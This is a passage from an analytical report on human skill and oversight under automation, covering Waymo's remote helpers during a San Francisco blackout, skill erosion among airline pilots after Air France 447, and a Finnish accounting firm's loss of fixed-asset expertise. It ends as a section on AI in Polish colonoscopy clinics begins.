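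Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven companies how often their helpers intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo called the information a trade secret and also withheld its ratio of helpers to cars. It argued that the number of requests is not material to judging its software, since the software resolves most of them itself. That is reasonable as a point about how well the cars drive, but without the request rate and the number of helpers, nobody outside the company can tell how close its helpers are to their limit on an ordinary evening.

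### The burden on the city

On 2 March 2026, San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators, held a hearing on the blackout. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports in its account of the hearing that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. This fits Waymo's filing, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593. SFCTA also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That cannot be right if only 829 were in the area, so SFCTA probably counted stops as cars.

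At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that caused the blackout. First responders moved at least two cars themselves. City staff complained that Waymo was slow to respond to them, taking almost an hour in one case. Waymo said the surge in requests had delayed its hotline for first responders too, so the blackout that stranded the cars also made it harder for the city to get them moved.

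Waymo apologised at the hearing and agreed with city officials that first responders have to remove too many disabled driverless cars. Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the companies.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. Nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension, which supports his criticism. In the invented example, pulling every moving car over after ten minutes would leave 79 cars waiting for an answer, compared with 187 after 55 minutes. But the software was also partly to blame, since the queue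 formed only because the cars waited for confirmation.

Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake. In December, San Francisco did not depend on Waymo to get around. Fortune spoke to a resident who took an Uber to the airport, though the driver had to swerve through a cluster of Waymos at the pickup point. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, want emergency plans to account for mass dependence on automated vehicles, because a city with few human drivers would have more trouble getting around without them.

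### What Waymo changed

Waymo's filing describes two fixes. A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the requests they send. At the hearing, the company said it had also increased training for its hotline dispatchers and begun to prioritise the most urgent problems. It would not say when it would have enough capacity to guarantee faster responses, or how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

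Marking a blackout region should help more than the alert, because it prevents much of the queue. It also removes some human checks at dark intersections, which is safe only if the software can handle them correctly without help. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, though helpers had confirmed some of them. The fix is specific to power cuts, and the next surge may have another cause.

### A wrong answer in Austin

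A helper can also answer promptly and get it wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required the car to stay where it was. The car's software sent a helper in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it illegally, and nobody crashed. The NTSB is still investigating and has not yet determined the cause.

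The car had been right to stop, so the human check led to an error instead of catching one. As Markey's report points out, the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo promises in its letter that its software will refuse an unsafe path. The software can compare a path with what its sensors detect, but a wrong answer to a factual question is presumably harder to reject, because the software asks only when it needs more information.

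It seems unlikely that a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence played a part, though Markey's report also suggests both as possibilities. Waymo's typical transmission delay from its American centres is 0.15 seconds each way, and the bus was standing still. Waymo requires its helpers to hold a driving licence, and those with foreign licences work in the Philippines. The helper may just have misread the picture. Waymo measures its helpers on speed as well as correctness, which could encourage hasty answers, but there is no evidence yet that it did so here.

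The Austin school district had already been reporting Waymo cars passing its buses since the start of the school year, and a month before this case Waymo had issued a recall to update the software in 3,067 cars. A software update cannot prevent a helper's mistake unless it lets the car overrule the helper's answer. One wrong answer is little evidence of how often helpers are wrong, but Waymo could estimate the rate because it logs every interaction and checks a sample for quality. It could also test helpers with questions whose answers it knows, using the recordings of real events on which it trains them.

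### What regulators have done since

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, while the Public Utilities Commission oversees their passenger services. The DMV finalised new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists training and qualification standards for remote helpers, a duty to report immobilised vehicles, and a power to limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it. The DMV says companies must also answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and that local emergency officials can electronically order driverless cars out of an area.

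The 30-second rule addresses slow answers to first responders' hotline calls, but it doesn't cover requests from cars. The DMV's power to limit fleets could be more useful against another surge, because the agency could stop a company from running more cars than its helpers can support. To set a sensible limit, the DMV would need the request rates and staffing ratios that the companies refused to give Markey.

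The emergency-response rules took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Three days later, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that some ran out of power and needed towing. It is unclear whether a shortage of helpers contributed.

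Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for tougher standards, citing the fireworks and the blackout. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes his letter, which mentions reports that the manual overrides for public-safety staff "did not work as designed". Lurie wanted a working override and proof that driverless fleets can handle large-scale incidents. Some residents wanted the cars kept away from big events altogether. Smith told the station that this might work temporarily but not permanently, because night-shift cleaners, emergency-room staff and others still need to travel.

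The DMV has also restricted Waymo directly, though for a different problem. It barred the company's cars from California's freeways starting 11 November 2026 after they repeatedly drove into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

In August 2026, California Public Utilities Commission staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California, after asking the company in May how it would keep riders safe during operational disruptions. San Diego's public transport agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco blackout. The Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the protest as outside the scope of the staff's review, leaving road safety to the DMV and wider policy to a separate rulemaking. In that rulemaking,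 Waymo had argued in January that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the Commission to address.

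## Airline pilots: what automation did to manual flying and how training responded

Airline flying offers the longest record of what happens to a human skill when a machine takes over most of the practice. Autopilots have flown airliners for decades, and by 1971 researchers were measuring how quickly pilots forget flying skills. On a modern airliner, automation can control the aircraft from just after take-off until landing. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, estimate that airline pilots use it 90% of the time. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reports this estimate, but no industry-wide data existed to confirm it.

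Cockpit automation is more dependable than most AI. Regulators certify it before airlines may use it, and it rarely fails. It mostly follows fixed rules, so the same inputs give the same response. When it loses the data it needs, it typically disconnects and sounds an alarm, whereas a language model gives no warning when a letter it drafts is wrong. Pilots therefore often know when they have to take over, but they get little practice at doing so.

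### From flying to monitoring

The autopilot and autothrottle move the controls. A flight management computer follows the route the pilots entered, calculates when to turn and descend, and shows the aircraft's position on a map. An alerting system detects faults and suggests remedies. The pilots' main job is now to check that this equipment is doing what they intended.

Pilots are supposed to follow the computer's work actively. When it calculates where to begin the descent, for instance, they should make a rough calculation of their own. This would keep them in practice and catch errors, provided they do it. Pilots were already poor at monitoring before today's cockpits. An NTSB study of 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 found monitoring errors in 31, though it covered only accidents in which the crew played a part.

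Pilots also have fewer chances to fly by hand than they used to. Above 29,000 feet, airliners may pass as close as 1,000 feet above or below each other, and airlines require pilots to use the autopilot to keep that spacing. Busy airports have added precise satellite-guided routes that also rely on automation.

### Which skills fade

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

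Airline pilots never stop flying, so Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* whether years of automation have a similar effect. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. A co-pilot working for the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice and did not point out problems.

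The pilots' hand-and-eye control was mostly sound. When they flew arrivals without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, they went off course in one of 48 assignments and strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in seven. With all the automation on, they made no course errors and four speed errors, but the differences were not statistically significant.

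Pilots had more trouble when they mixed manual and automatic control than when they flew fully by hand. When they had to break off a landing and climb away, they made speed errors in 12 of 32 cases while steering by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on. They made two such errors without those aids. Casner and colleagues had seen a weaker version of this pattern during arrivals, and suggested that pilots may not fully understand the autothrottle when they use it without the autopilot.

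The pilots did much worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to use charts and radio beacons, which all 16 had learned to do in training but none still practised. Nearly all could tune the beacon and fly to it, but only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Four failed to begin a descent they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misplaced the point for breaking off the approach by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. The pilots still knew how to work the old equipment, but lost track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

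The researchers also disabled the alerting system and introduced instrument faults without warning. The faults were in effect seeded errors, and the table shows how many of the 16 pilots caught them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Worked out the fault | Strayed from height or heading, or set off the stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
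| Heading indicator is skewed | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Every airspeed display is wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Nearly everyone noticed a problem, but many were slow to deal with it. Fifteen pilots worked out that the airspeed was wrong, a catch rate of 94%. But 15 also set off the stall warning, which signals that the wings are about to lose lift, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. Unlike a caseworker, a pilot may not have time to puzzle over an error. Pilots who said their airline's refresher training covered confusing instrument readings did no better than the others, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar faults.

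About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that mental skills fade under automation unless pilots actively follow the flight. This is plausible, but with 16 volunteers, the pattern could also mean that some people are more easily distracted, with or without automation. Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the experiment shows which skills were weak but not how much they had declined.

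Other tests make hand-and-eye control look less secure. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. The FAA's standard required a score of 4 out of 5, but the pilots' average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs. Differences in marking probably explain part of the disagreement. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale, so rough flying could go uncounted.

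Four-fifths of Gillen's pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but much hand-flying consists of following the flight director's cues, which gives less practice than flying without them. Of the Boeing 747 pilots, 11 at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off, but only two did so with the flight director off as well.

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand without a flight director. Recent practice was a better predictor of their precision than total experience or time since flight school. Hand-and-eye control therefore does fade, and long experience does not fully protect it, but performance on the mental tasks seems to decline more and with worse consequences. Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend giving long-haul crews, who make only a few flights a month, extra training or more opportunities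 to switch to short-haul flying.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the French accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft carried several probes in case one failed, but the ice affected them together, a correlated failure. The measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against stalling. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, so two co-pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand at 35,000 feet.

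The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, while a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. To recover, a pilot has to lower the nose, but the co-pilot mostly kept pulling back. The probes cleared within about a minute, and the captain returned about half a minute later, but none of the three worked out that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the sea within four and a half minutes of the handover, according to AeroSafety World (2012).

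That is far longer than the seconds Uber's operator had in Tempe. Casner (2014) draws the same contrast between aircraft and cars, noting that aviation has more backups and that pilots at high altitude have more time to deal with a problem. The extra time did little to help a crew who could not work out what was wrong.

The Air France 447 crash is closer to a case of never-skilling, where people never learn a skill, than to one of skill erosion. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained in manual handling at high altitude, or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. They had little chance to learn this at work, because the autopilot normally flies the aircraft at that height. The BEA's list of causes includes "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", as AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes it. But nobody had measured how well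 the co-pilots could fly by hand in earlier years, so nobody can tell how much skill, if any, they had lost to automation.

The displays and warnings also misled the crew. The aircraft's computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but no display showed this clearly. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the system rejected the readings, and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action. The flight director disappeared and reappeared, at times with cues to raise the nose. The BEA thought that the shock of the disconnection had disrupted the co-pilots' teamwork as well.

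FLYING Magazine's *The Final Chapter* seems too narrow in interpreting the BEA's findings as almost entirely about the crew's training and expectations, given how the stall warning behaved. A general loss of flying skill is an even weaker explanation. In a simulator study by Casner and colleagues, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, although only five added thrust. But they knew they were in an experiment and may have learned from the crash.

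### How training changed

In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. That November it published a rule requiring more manual flying in simulators, including arrivals and departures, stall recovery, and loss of reliable airspeed. US airlines had until 2019 to comply, ten years after the Air France crash.

The DOT Office of Inspector General visited nine airlines between the rule's publication and that deadline, and found that two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One restricted it to "low-threat" environments, which its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, encountered. Only two of the nine analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. None of the initial simulator programmes the auditors reviewed specified how much time pilots should spend flying by hand, and only five of 19 training plans mentioned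 monitoring. One examiner told the auditors that most pilots switch on the autopilot as soon as they can during a test, to avoid mistakes, so a pilot can pass without showing much ability to fly when the autopilot fails.

The inspector general wanted the FAA to define measurable tasks for training and testing pilots' monitoring. The FAA refused to base training on such metrics and offered guidance on pilots' duties instead. The inspector general also asked for standards to judge whether pilots get enough manual practice. The FAA pointed to its 2013 rule but did not explain how it knew the rule was sufficient. The inspector general left both recommendations open.

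The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) later gave more detailed guidance. It advises airlines to encourage pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and potentially an entire flight. The captain should decide when this is sensible, based on factors such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience. The FAA treats manual flying as mental as well as physical work, in line with the experiments. It also warns that many simulator exercises are so familiar that they may not measure pilots' true skill. It suggests an unexpected test instead, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with no flight director, autothrust or guidance from air traffic control.

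The simulator manoeuvres are compulsory, but hand-flying on ordinary flights is only recommended. The FAA also tells airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they have validated scientific evidence for the number. This is reasonable, because the experiments do not establish how much practice is enough. But without a number, an inspector has little basis for telling an airline that its pilots hand-fly too little.

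Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots do not fly by hand because they fear triggering alerts in the flight-data monitoring that airlines use to find safety problems. It also cites an analysis at one large airline, where 30% of pilots made excessive back-and-forth rudder movements after disconnecting the autopilot during an approach. Monitoring can reveal a weakness like this, but it can also make it worse if pilots avoid practising because they expect to get into trouble.

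### What made repair possible

Airline pilots need a licence and have to keep passing tests, so when investigators find that pilots lack a skill, a regulator can make training in it compulsory for every pilot at every airline. Airlines pay for the simulator sessions, and none can undercut its competitors by skipping required ones. Instructors can also use the simulator to introduce faults that would be too dangerous on a real flight.

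The industry also has unusually good information about its own mistakes. Accident investigators publish their findings, pilots report errors through voluntary programmes, and airlines collect data from ordinary flights. The hypothetical benefits office would have to create all of this itself, because nobody licenses caseworkers to calculate payments by hand or requires the office to pay for practice.

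Practice is easier to organise for people who once had the skill. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring results for hand-and-eye control depend on pilots having mastered it early on, and might not hold if initial training emphasised it less. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, cites research showing that pilots with a lot of hand-flying experience in small aircraft often have stronger manual skills when they move to automated ones. Airbus similarly planned its A350 training so that the first simulator session was devoted to manual flying, and pilots would learn to control the aircraft before learning its automation.

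### Flying with fewer pilots

Two pilots can check each other's work, and one can take over if the other falls ill. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet, although one may take a short nap in the seat. In June 2025 the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, concluded that, with current cockpits, the proposal could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as keeping two pilots on duty.

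In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, commissioned by EASA, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) describe the difficulties of leaving one pilot alone at the controls. A pilot usually notices quickly when a colleague becomes ill, while existing equipment is slower and less accurate, especially when symptoms are subtle. The researchers also found no adequate substitute for a second pilot's cross-checks. A pilot woken in an emergency may be groggy for up to 35 minutes, according to earlier studies, though the researchers found no effect on performance in their own small simulator experiment. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because the lone pilot cannot leave the seat for up to two and a half hours.

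These findings do not prove the idea unsafe, because Rutten and colleagues could not judge how well some of the systems meant to support the lone pilot would work. Manufacturers had not given them the details. EASA says a future "smart cockpit" that monitors the pilot's alertness and reduces the workload might make smaller crews possible. It wants evidence from normal two-pilot flights first, whereas Uber removed the second person in Tempe without comparable evidence.

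The International Transport Workers' Federation's *Safety Starts With 2* calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation". Rutten and colleagues expected little financial benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and found no sign that they planned to. Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) reports that EASA had already postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030. The new tasks in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* include work on crew alerting systems but nothing on reducing crew size.

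On 29 September 2026, the FAA withdrew exemptions that had allowed one pilot to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets certified for two pilots (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*).

A month later, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, published a survey of about 7,200 of them. More than three-quarters reported "microsleeps", according to *Survey* (Daleo, 2026). Under the cruise proposal, nobody else in the cockpit would be awake to notice if the pilot left at the controls nodded off, although supporters could argue that tired pilots need more chances to sleep properly.

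## An accounting firm that switched off its software

Accountants at one Finnish firm had relied on specialised software for years and, unlike airline pilots, did not have to keep passing tests. They and their managers discovered how much skill they had lost only after the firm withdrew the software in 2015.

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), then more fully in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). They call the firm AccComp and use pseudonyms for its staff. AccComp has nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units keeps accounts for other companies.

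The software was conventional automation rather than AI. It followed fixed rules and, by all accounts, almost never made a mistake. The case therefore shows what can happen to the fallback when a system works so well that nobody has to think about the task, rather than how people fail to catch a machine's errors. AI could have the same effect if it became equally reliable.

### Two sets of figures for one machine

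A fixed asset is something a company buys for long-term use, such as a building or a machine. Companies usually spread its cost over several years, which is called depreciation. Companies in Finland often depreciate an asset one way in their accounts and another way for tax. According to Microsoft, which sells accounting software, one common method deducts the same amount each year, while another deducts a percentage of the remaining value. Tax law requires companies to calculate the difference between accounting and tax depreciation and record it in their accounts. Azets, an accounting firm, says a company cannot deduct more for tax than it has recorded as an expense.

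Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000. It spreads the cost evenly over ten years in its accounts, but deducts 25% of the remaining value each year for tax.

| Year | Depreciation in the accounts | Depreciation for tax | Difference to record | Total difference so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10,000 | €25,000 | €15,000 | €15,000 |
| 2 | €10,000 | €18,750 | €8,750 | €23,750 |
| 3 | €10,000 | €14,063 | €4,063 | €27,813 |
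| 4 | €10,000 | €10,547 | €547 | €28,359 |
| 5 | €10,000 | €7,910 | −€2,090 | €26,270 |

An accountant who forgets the difference for two years leaves a gap of €23,750 on this one machine. AccComp's clients included energy companies with very large fixed assets. Companies can also record depreciation in their accounts but save the tax deduction for later, and the accountant has to report this on a separate form.

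The rules change often, and official guidance gives little practical advice on applying them, so accountants learn mainly by doing the work. They are also legally responsible for the tax reports they prepare. Misconduct can lead to extra tax for the company or, in extreme cases, a prison sentence for the accountant.

### Seven years with the software

For the decade before 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of this work by hand, because the firm's general accounting system did not suit the Finnish rules. The work was slow, and errors and unclear items were so frequent that the accountants routinely had to answer the tax agency's questions.

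In 2008 the firm added software made for fixed assets. The accountants entered an asset's price and chose a depreciation method, and the software calculated the figures, recorded the differences and produced a report that looked like the official tax form. Its makers updated it whenever the law changed. It also supplied answers to questions the tax agency was likely to ask. Mary, one of the accountants, recalled pasting them into replies without much thought.

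AccComp made some effort to preserve its accountants' knowledge. It appointed one of them as "key user", who attended outside training and taught the others about changes in the rules. But only the key user had to attend that training, and nobody assessed what the others knew. Amy, another accountant, often stopped listening in the internal sessions because the software would apply the new rules anyway. Sue, an accountant who had joined the firm years before the software arrived, said of its reports that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". The software also had a help function that explained how it had processed each item, but the staff rarely used it.

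### The switch-off

In 2015 AccComp's senior managers decided to move all the firm's accounting to one central system. They retired the specialised fixed-asset software to simplify and standardise the firm's IT, not because it was faulty. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to calculating depreciation in Excel. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, Rinta-Kahila said the firm expected fixed-asset accountants to be able to manage without the software.

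Neither the managers nor the accountants realised how much the software had been doing. Before the switch, the accountants asked for features they wanted in the new system, but they could not ask for functions they had never noticed. Sue recalled that the project left out a supposed "luxury feature" that turned out to record the depreciation differences. The key user was unhappy with the decision and left soon afterwards, taking much of the firm's remaining expertise with them.

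Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences for two years, according to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018). The accountants could not correct the figures themselves, so AccComp had to pay the software's makers to trace the missing amounts and produce correct reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions, and a client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures now.

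The accountants pleaded with their managers to restore the automatic functions. The managers mostly resisted because they thought the accountants should have the knowledge themselves. Carol, who ran the unit and knew fixed-asset accounting well, had asked one accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from, and the accountant could say only that they were from the software's report.

### Relearning the work

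The accountants studied tax law and the old software's manual, and consulted colleagues in other departments. They could still open old client files in the retired software, so they compared its figures with their own to work out how it had calculated them. AccComp ran workshops on example cases and sent staff to Chamber of Commerce courses, this time making attendance compulsory. The accountants also wrote manuals so that the knowledge would not be lost again.

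By mid-2017, roughly two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. Sue, who had mostly done basic accounting, now spent most of the working day on fixed assets and disliked the change.

Much of the recovery depended on the old software and its makers. AccComp would have struggled more if the makers had gone out of business and the old files had disappeared. An organisation could face a similar problem if its AI supplier withdraws a model. The speed of relearning also affects whether people go back to working unaided when they have a choice. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a group that has come to rely on AI returns to independent work only if people relearn quickly enough. The speed required does not depend on how quickly they lost the skill.

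### What the interviews can establish

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conducted 25 interviews with 16 people between November 2016 and September 2020. Thirteen worked at AccComp, two at the software company and one at the national association of accounting firms. The researchers were studying automation more generally and came across the problem by chance. By then the firm had stopped using the software, so they relied on people's memories of the years before. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before, during or after the firm's use of the software. Even the starting date is uncertain, because the firm used the software for over a decade according to the 2018 account but for seven years according to the 2023 account.

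Only four of the interviewees had experienced the loss of skill first-hand, and the term fits some of them better than others. Sue is the clearest example of an experienced accountant who lost a skill. Amy had never done fixed-asset accounting by hand before the software arrived, so hers is a case of never-skilling. Mary started in the department at around the same time and never built up Sue's depth of knowledge.

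The errors after the switch do not prove a decline on their own, since errors had also been common before 2008. Some of the trouble probably came from a poorly planned change of system and the key user's departure. But the accountants had missed a whole step without realising it existed, and Amy and Sue both said they were unsure how to do work they were responsible for. This is good evidence that the firm could no longer do the task unaided, but weak evidence of how much skill each person had lost, or how quickly.

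A single case also can't show how often this happens. Researchers seldom study companies that switch off software without trouble, and few companies that run into trouble want to discuss it.

### How reliance weakens the fallback

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case by adapting a model that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". In a standard example, a tired person can sleep better or drink more coffee. Coffee works sooner, but it makes it easier to keep sleeping badly, so the person comes to need more of it.

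At AccComp, the burden was the slow, difficult work on fixed assets. The accountants could make it easier by doing it attentively until they became good at it, which took time, or by handing it to the software, which helped at once. After they handed it over and nothing went wrong, they became complacent and paid less attention to three parts of the job.

The first was awareness of the activity, meaning that an accountant follows the steps even when the software carries them out. The accountants stopped doing this, so nobody noticed when the software no longer recorded depreciation differences. They also neglected to maintain their competence, because the software's makers kept track of the law for them. Finally, they stopped assessing the output. Sending reports to the tax agency unchecked saved time, but it also removed a regular occasion to think about how the figures fitted together.

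As the accountants lost skill, they found it harder to work without the software, so they had more reason to rely on it. The software also freed staff for other work, so the unit performed well and the managers saw no reason to insist on training. With less training, the accountants paid even less attention to the task.

The help function could have taught the accountants how the software worked, but knowing an explanation was available also made them more comfortable not looking it up. Stronger outside pressure might have broken the cycle. For example, the profession could have required regular proof of competence, as aviation does.

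The researchers built the model from the interviews, so its fit with them is not an independent test. They showed it to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who recognised the pattern. The model contains no numbers and cannot predict how fast a skill will fade. The idea that reliance keeps growing also seems slightly inaccurate in this case, since the software did most of the work from the start. Instead, doing without the software became harder, which is a form of lock-in.

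Such a loss could also result from a deliberate choice rather than complacency. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that foresees the loss of skill and still lets it happen, because practice costs money and adds little while an automated checker works well. In an illustration with invented figures, a better checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3%. The organisation then stops routine practice, and when the checker first fails, the organisation detects only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% for one that had the weaker checker. AccComp's managers did not knowingly make such a choice. But if the model is right, warning managers about complacency will not be enough where neglecting practice saves money.

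### Why nobody noticed

The accountants had no chance to discover that they were losing their skill, because they never did the work without the software. They could produce correct reports without being able to explain them, so skill at using the software was easy to mistake for skill at accounting. In a theoretical paper, *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) raise the possibility that AI assistants could hide a loss of skill from their users in the same way.

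The managers had even less evidence of a problem. The tax agency asked fewer questions, the auditors did not complain and the accountants had more time for other work. These improvements were real, but they did not depend on whether the accountants still understood depreciation. The key user's training sessions also made it seem that somebody was looking after the firm's knowledge. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, called the software "too perfect" in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating* (Athow, 2025), and pointed out that nobody has a reason to raise such an issue while everything works.

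AccComp had therefore built up safety debt, even though its software hardly ever made mistakes. A simple test would have revealed this debt before the managers switched off the software. They could have asked the accountants to prepare one client's report without the software and compared that report with the version prepared using it.

### Was the skill obsolete?

Perhaps AccComp had lost a skill it no longer needed, and the mistake was switching off the software. It was faster and more accurate than the accountants had been, and the trouble started only when the managers took it away.

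Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that people should let some skills go, such as changing gear by hand. They object to the loss when workers remain accountable for a task but no longer understand it well enough to respond if the automation fails. By this standard, the AccComp accountants still needed their skill while the software was running, because they were legally responsible for reports that they could not properly check. The software's calculations were reliable, but an accountant could still enter the wrong price or choose the wrong depreciation method.

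This standard requires accountants to understand the work, but they don't need to be able to do all of it by hand. An accountant who knows that the books must include a depreciation difference, and roughly how large it should be, can spot a missing one without calculating hundreds of them in Excel.

Accountability is not quite enough as a test, though, because AccComp would need a fallback even if a contract made the software's makers responsible for errors. Gan and Gan suggest a more practical way to decide which checking skills to keep. An organisation should name an error it has to catch, work out what evidence would remain without the automated check, and ask whether its staff could go on catching the error until help arrived.

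At AccComp, the error was a missing depreciation difference, and the remaining evidence was a balance sheet that did not match. The firm could get help from the software's makers, so it arguably did not need the skill to repair years of old figures itself. But it did need someone who could notice the problem, because it called for help only after outsiders had started asking questions. Paid help would also be less dependable if related failures affected many customers at once.

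No test can permanently settle which skills are worth keeping, because circumstances change. Penttinen told Athow that a skill that seems redundant now may be needed later, and recommended that companies consider how likely they are to lose a tool, including through their own decisions. Rinta-Kahila writes in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that there is no universal answer to which skills to keep.

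Rinta-Kahila says the accounting team's manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency left the team unprepared. The manager had earlier told the researchers that profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that "automation is the way to go". He was frustrated that AccComp had withdrawn the software without an equivalent replacement, but he also called the relearning "a good return to the roots", because people who understand the figures are more likely to question a wrong one. AccComp later tried to automate some of the repetitive fixed-asset work in its new system. This time it wanted the whole team to have the expertise, with the team leader stepping in only when nobody else could solve a problem.

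## Colonoscopy in Poland: detection without AI after AI arrived

Nobody knows how skilled AccComp's accountants were before their software arrived. Colonoscopy clinics keep better records, because they routinely count how often their doctors find precancerous growths. After four Polish clinics introduced AI in late 2021, their doctors found these growths less often when working without it than they had before. The study that reported this decline is the one that worried the Association of American Medical Colleges. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, looked for direct evidence that AI leaves clinicians worse at working unaided and found only this study.

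### What the doctors look for

An adenoma is a growth on the lining of the large bowel that can slowly turn into cancer. In a colonoscopy, a doctor (an endoscopist) guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining on a screen while pulling it back. Doctors can usually remove an adenoma during the same examination, so finding one can prevent cancer.

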